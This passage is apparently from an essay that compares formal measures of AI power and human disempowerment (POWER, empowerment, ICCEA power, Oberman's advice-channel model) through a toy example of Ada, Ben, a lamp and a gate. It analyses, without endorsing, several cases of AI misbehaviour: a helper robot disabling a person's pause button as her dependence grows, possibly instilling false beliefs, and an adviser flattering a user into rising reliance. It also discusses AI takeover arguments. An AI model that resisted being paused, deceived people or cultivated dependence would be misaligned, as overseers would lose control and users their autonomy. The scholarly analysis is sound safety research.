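This isolates Ada's power over Ben, but only because whoever built the model already knew that Ben was a person and the lamp was not. It also leaves out how she achieves her goals. Her score for goals about Ben is 2/3 whether she can carry him out, threaten him or give him truthful reasons to go, as long as each method always works. A more detailed description of the states could record whether Ben left out of fear, and some goals would then reward that and others would not. But the modeller would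 have to decide in advance which differences matter. So the measures support the inclusion claim but give little support to the demarcation claim.

### How much each outcome counts

A total score also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose a world consists of ten lamps and a city's water supply, each either on or off, with independent rewards for all 2,048 combinations. System A controls the lamps and system B controls the water, and whatever a system doesn't control is on or off at random. A has a POWER of about 0.98 and an empowerment of 10 bits. B has a POWER of about 0.505, hardly more than an agent that controls nothing, and an empowerment of 1 bit, yet it has far more power over the people of the city.

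Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about empowerment. An assistant that tries to maximise a user's empowerment may choose an interface that gives the user wide influence over things irrelevant to all of the user's possible goals, even when another interface would let the user achieve every one of those goals.

For POWER, the obvious remedy is to use a distribution of goals in which the water matters more than the lamps. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on this choice. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, an agent has the most POWER when it is shut down. They therefore prove theorems about what holds for most versions of any given distribution, where the versions are made by swapping the rewards of different states. This avoids favouring any particular goal, but it treats a state in which a city has no water as interchangeable with one in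 which a lamp is off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, each representing a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there. Thorstad concludes that either we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states. He uses the example against the theorems' predictions, but it also raises a problem for the measure. With independent rewards, a system gains POWER if a modeller divides its harmless states more finely, even though it has gained no power over anyone.

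Tarsney avoids some of these problems by not using a single number. On his account, one position gives an agent more power than another if it allows the agent to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. When Ada controls both the lamp and Ben, she can produce every distribution that she could produce with the lamp alone, and more, so she has more power. But if she could control only the lamp or only Ben, with the other left to chance, neither range would include the other, so neither position would give her more power. Tarsney also considers a looser ranking, on which two positions are equal if swapping some outcomes turns one into the other. On that ranking, control of the lamp and control of Ben are equal.

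He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In the case of four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, Ada can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, she can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If she only wants to avoid one outcome, the first position guarantees that she will, while the second gives her a 5/6 chance. If she wants only one outcome, the first gives her a 1/3 chance of getting it and the second a 1/2 chance. Her choice therefore depends on whether she is easy or hard to please. To give a single figure for an AI system's power, we have to assume something about its goals, even before we ask whose lives the system affects.

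### Abilities that an agent does not know how to use

POWER assumes that the agent always acts in the best way for its goal. Turner and colleagues note that this can give strange results. For example, you could buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery with high probability.

The problem seems especially serious for power over people. A chatbot can produce any message of a given length, and perhaps one of these messages would persuade Ben to hand over his savings. If so, the best policy for the goal "Ben hands over his savings" is to send that message, and POWER counts the chatbot as able to get the money, even if no one, including the chatbot, could find the words. POWER would likewise count the students who pressed buttons as able to shock someone, even though they didn't know that the buttons did this.

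Turner and colleagues offer a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the best possible policy. In their example, a world has five possible final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about this world and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it scores 3/4. An agent that could find all five would score 5/6. This version is more useful for judging an actual system because it measures something nearer to Morriss's ableness, but using it requires finding out what the system knows how to do.

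### Whether one agent's power reduces another's

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long time horizons will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but they add that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney also leaves the question open. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would defer to any one of them who suggested other toppings. In his sense, each friend has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. He thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, because each can then get what they want only if the others can't prevent it.

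Measures of this kind usually hold other people's conduct fixed, as the pizza example does and the lamp example did with Ben's. The logic ATL instead defines an agent's power as what it can guarantee whatever the others do, under which none of the friends could guarantee any topping. It is also odd to say that nobody in this group is subject to anyone, since each friend has power over all the others by Gilabert's definition. The pizza case shows that an agent can have power over people without reducing what they can achieve.

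In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos studies games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is another's loss. He defines a player's POWER as the average best reward the player could get, given the other players' strategies. He proves that the players' POWERs add up to at least the fixed total, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others.

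Suppose Ada puts the lamp in the yard or the hall while Ben chooses where to sit. He scores 1 if he gets the light, and she scores 1 if he doesn't. Otherwise they score 0. If she always uses the hall and he always sits in the yard, her POWER is 1. His is also 1, because he could get the light every time by moving to the hall. Their POWERs add up to 2, although only one of them can win on any evening. If both toss coins, each wins half the time whatever the other does, so their POWERs are 1/2 each. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at using their opportunities. He suspects that players with identical rewards are the opposite case, which would fit Tarsney's friends.

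The result is about opponents in complete conflict, not power over people as such. Ben's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2 when Ada becomes unpredictable, and hers falls by the same amount when he becomes unpredictable, but neither gains any control over what the other does.

Tarsney was partly answering Thorstad, who had criticised theorems like those of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad argues that POWER is too general to support claims about human disempowerment. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people may close off some of an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

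The table supports this last point only in part. Ada's POWER over goals about both is 4/5 if she decides what Ben does, 2/3 if he always leaves, and 37/60 if he acts at random. So an agent that sought POWER in this model would rather control Ben than get rid of him, and would rather get rid of him than leave him unpredictable. The order could change if the states recorded whether Ben had made up his own mind. Some goals would then reward his doing so, and Ada could not reach those outcomes if she decided for him.

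Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He uses "AI power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money or computing technology. He argues that showing that AI systems will acquire much of this power does not show that people will lose power, and that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power. The lamp example also shows that one party can gain power without another losing it, at least if nobody else was using the second lamp. Ada's score rises by 11/60 whether she gains control of that lamp or of Ben, but someone else loses the power to decide something only when she gains control of Ben.

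## Measures that start from the power of the person affected

POWER and empowerment measure what Ada gains when she takes control of Ben, but not what he loses. Some recent work in AI safety instead measures how much a person can do and how an AI system changes that. If this approach works, we could define Ada's power over Ben as her ability to change *his* power.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

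Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to aim at increasing people's power, so they need a way to measure it. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. Their AI system, which they call a robot, does not guess which goal a person actually has. It considers many possible goals, works out the probability V(g) that the person would reach each goal g if she had it, and combines the results:

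W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

W is the person's *ICCEA power* ("informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power). The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1, set to 2 in the paper's experiment. Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits, as with empowerment. Raising the probabilities to the power ζ lowers the score for unreliable results. For example, someone who can choose between two certain prizes has 1 bit. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between a different pair of prizes, she can reach each of the four prizes with a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has 0 bits.

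The constraints concern what the person knows and how well she chooses. The robot first predicts what she would do in pursuit of each goal. It assumes that she has fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, which reflect social norms and may be wrong. It also assumes that she acts partly from habit, and otherwise tends to pick the better act but sometimes fails to. She is assumed to expect the robot to take the worst act that it has not ruled out by a commitment. The robot then calculates how often she would reach the goal given what it will actually do. Heitzig and Potham include her pessimism because it gives the robot a reason to make promises, and they don't claim that people are this pessimistic about robots.

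We can put Ada in the robot's place. Suppose Ben can't see whether the gate is open until after he has decided whether to set off. His possible goals are being out at noon and being in at noon. He makes no mistakes, and he tosses a coin when two acts look equally good to him.

| What Ada does | Chance that Ben gets out if he wants to | Chance that he stays in if he wants to | His ICCEA power |
|---|---|---|---|
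| Locks the gate | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Leaves it open but promises nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 0.32 bits |
| Binds herself to leave it open | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

In the middle row, when Ben wants to go out, he expects to find the gate locked. Setting off looks as useless as staying, so he tosses a coin. But the gate is open, so he gets out half the time. Ada's promise more than triples his power without changing what she does.

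To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham have the robot add up 1/2^W for everyone and try to keep the total low, now and in the future. If Ben and Cora can each reach two goals, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one of Ben's goals, leaving him no choice, his share alone becomes 1. The total is then above 1 however many goals Cora gains, so no gain for her can make up for his loss.

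Their experiment used a small simulated grid with one robot, one human, a key and a locked door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach, and it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. This demonstrates that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing what she wants. It is weak evidence for anything more, because opening the door was the obvious way to increase the number of squares the human could reach, and an experiment with only one human could not test the rule for sharing power among people.

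### Deriving the measure and the behavior

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, justify the formulas with axioms. For example, adding a goal that a person cannot reach should leave her power unchanged, and her powers in two unrelated situations should add up. They prove that any measure satisfying these and a few similar conditions must have the form above, with ζ greater than 1. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to a population not change the population's total power, which keeps the focus on people with little power.

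They then work out what a robot with this objective would do in simple cases:

- It offers a limited menu. If a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, and ζ is 2, the best menu has six options. A robot that maximised her empowerment would offer as many as it could.
- It asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and is fairly patient, the robot asks back once before it obeys. The 2025 paper had it ask twice, because there the first round of waiting cost her nothing.
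- It makes binding commitments when it can.
- It usually lets people pause it but not destroy it.

The last result depends on how much people rely on the robot. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. The more she depends on the robot, the more reason it has to disable the button. Her power includes everything she can do with its help, so her dependence does not count as a loss. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them reach their goals. They suggest changing the objective to discourage both dependence and deception.

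### What a person can guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures people's power in a way that does register dependence. He considers an AI adviser that can only send messages. At each step the person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. His reliance changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

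where η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades.

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals, which critics such as Thorstad regard as the weak point of POWER.
- It must measure steering, the ability to make outcomes different, and not the good luck of being somewhere pleasant.
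- It must be zero when the messages have no effect, and equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- It must allow us to calculate a loss, by subtracting what the person can now attain from what he could have attained at the start.

Oberman then defines the two parties' power differently. The person's power is what he can *guarantee* for each thing he might value, whatever the adviser says. The adviser's power is the furthest it can move events, for better or worse, from the course they would have taken without it. Oberman thinks a single definition for both would either credit the adviser with things the person achieves by his own resourcefulness, or leave out a message that changes nothing today but closes off options. "Carry on as you were" could be such a message if it also flatters the person into checking less.

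A person's reliance, ε, is the share of his behavior that follows the adviser's recommendations. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do unaided, then as ε rises the person's guarantee falls or stays the same, whatever he values. Oberman's main theorem applies this to the popular argument that a system which only talks is safe because people are free to ignore it. Suppose the system's makers check at launch that no message can shift a person's behavior by more than his current ε. Every message passes this check, by the definition of ε. But the adviser can raise ε over time, and Oberman proves that the level of ε at launch sets no limit on the loss, short of losing everything, that holds for advisers of every degree of patience.

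In his example, a user chooses each round between a hard task he values and an easy one he does not. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units at once and raises it by up to 0.01 units in every later round, with each round worth 5 per cent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the first such message adds back only 0.097 units, so the adviser never sends one, but in a session of 16 rounds it adds back 0.102, so the adviser does. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the adviser's best policy is to send 64 of these messages in a row, after which the user follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

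These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real assistant. In the model, reliance grows with flattery but not with the quality of the advice, and Oberman calls his equation a caricature. He also leaves out people who use advice to form plans of their own. He proves that they can guarantee at least as much, but he doesn't prove that their guarantee always falls as reliance grows.

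### Ada's power over Ben's power

None of these papers defines one person's power over another, and Heitzig and Potham note that they did not study people's ability to influence each other's power. But we can build two definitions from them. Ada's power over Ben could be the *range* between the most and the least power she could leave him with, which is 1 bit in the table. It could also be the *gap* between what Ben could guarantee if she were not there and what he can guarantee now, which adapts Oberman's idea of loss. If the gate would be open without Ada, the gap is Ben's entire ability to get out.

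The two definitions disagree about Cora, who owns the only ladder in a yard whose gate has rusted shut. Under the range, as in the logic ATL, she has as much power over Ben as Ada has with her key. Under the gap, she has none, because Ben could not get out without her anyway. Many people would agree that someone who can merely help has no power. But under the gap, a guardian also has no power over a newborn who would die without her, and a water company has no power over a town with no other source of water. These mistakes seem worse than overstating Cora's power, so the range is the better definition, though it treats every possible helper as having some power over the people she could help.

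Both definitions give a sensible answer when the person with power is kind. If Ada has the key and has always left the gate open, she could still lock it, so neither the range nor the gap shrinks. Oberman describes an adviser that only recommends what the person was already going to do. The person does as well as he would alone, yet his guarantee still falls as his reliance grows. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee", and cites Pettit's account of domination as the idea behind his definition. By contrast, if Ben can see the gate before he sets off, he has 1 bit of ICCEA power whether or not Ada has promised anything.

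A guardian who puts a child to bed at eight reduces what the child can do that evening, and may increase what he can do as an adult. The range covers both effects, so she has power over him whether or not it is good for him. Abizadeh's view has the same implication.

Persuasion is a harder case for these measures. If Ada gives Ben good reasons to leave, he can still do everything he could do before, so she seems to have used no power over him. But if only one of two gates opens and Ada alone knows which, telling him raises his chance of getting out from 1/2 to 1, and she has power over him because she could keep quiet. If she talks him out of wanting to leave, his ICCEA power stays the same, because it does not depend on what he actually wants. Oberman leaves changes in people's wants for later work, and says that this puts Lukes's third kind of power, the shaping of desires, outside his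 model.

A threat can also leave the count unchanged. Suppose Ben's possible goals are the four combinations of being in or out and keeping or losing his letters. If Ada does nothing, he can be in or out with his letters. If she threatens to burn them unless he stays, he can be in with his letters or out without them. Either way, he can reach two of the four goals and so has 1 bit, unless the model also includes what he could do with the letters later. Oberman's guarantees do reflect the threat, because Ben can no longer guarantee both being out and having his letters.

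The size of the range depends on how finely we divide the goals, as with the lamps and the water supply. If we count each of 15 squares of the yard as a separate goal, along with being outside, locking the gate reduces Ben's power from 4 bits to 3.91. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem. Oberman avoids it by calculating the loss from what the person wanted at the start, but then the loss depends on luck again. If Ben only ever wanted to read in the yard, he loses nothing on this measure when the gate is locked. We can see what he has lost only from the full list of guarantees, for everything he might have valued.

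### A second agent in the definition

On the range definition, as in ATL, power-over is power-to applied twice, because the outcome Ada can bring about is how much Ben can bring about. This again supports the inclusion claim. Oberman uses two definitions, one for the harm the adviser could do and one for what the person could still secure in spite of it. This does not count against the claim, because both definitions describe abilities.

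But the definition can't refer to Ada alone. To calculate Ben's power, we need to know his options, his possible goals, what he knows, and what he expects her to do. This makes the demarcation claim more plausible than it was for POWER, since a lamp has no goals and nothing Ada does to it changes what it can achieve. The modeller still has to decide who has goals, and Heitzig and Potham expect that identifying who counts as human will be a problem in very large settings.

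The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out behavior control. When Ada moves the lamp and Ben follows it, she controls where he sits without changing how much power he has. So a defender of the reduction has to count both what Ada can get Ben to do and what she can leave him able to do.
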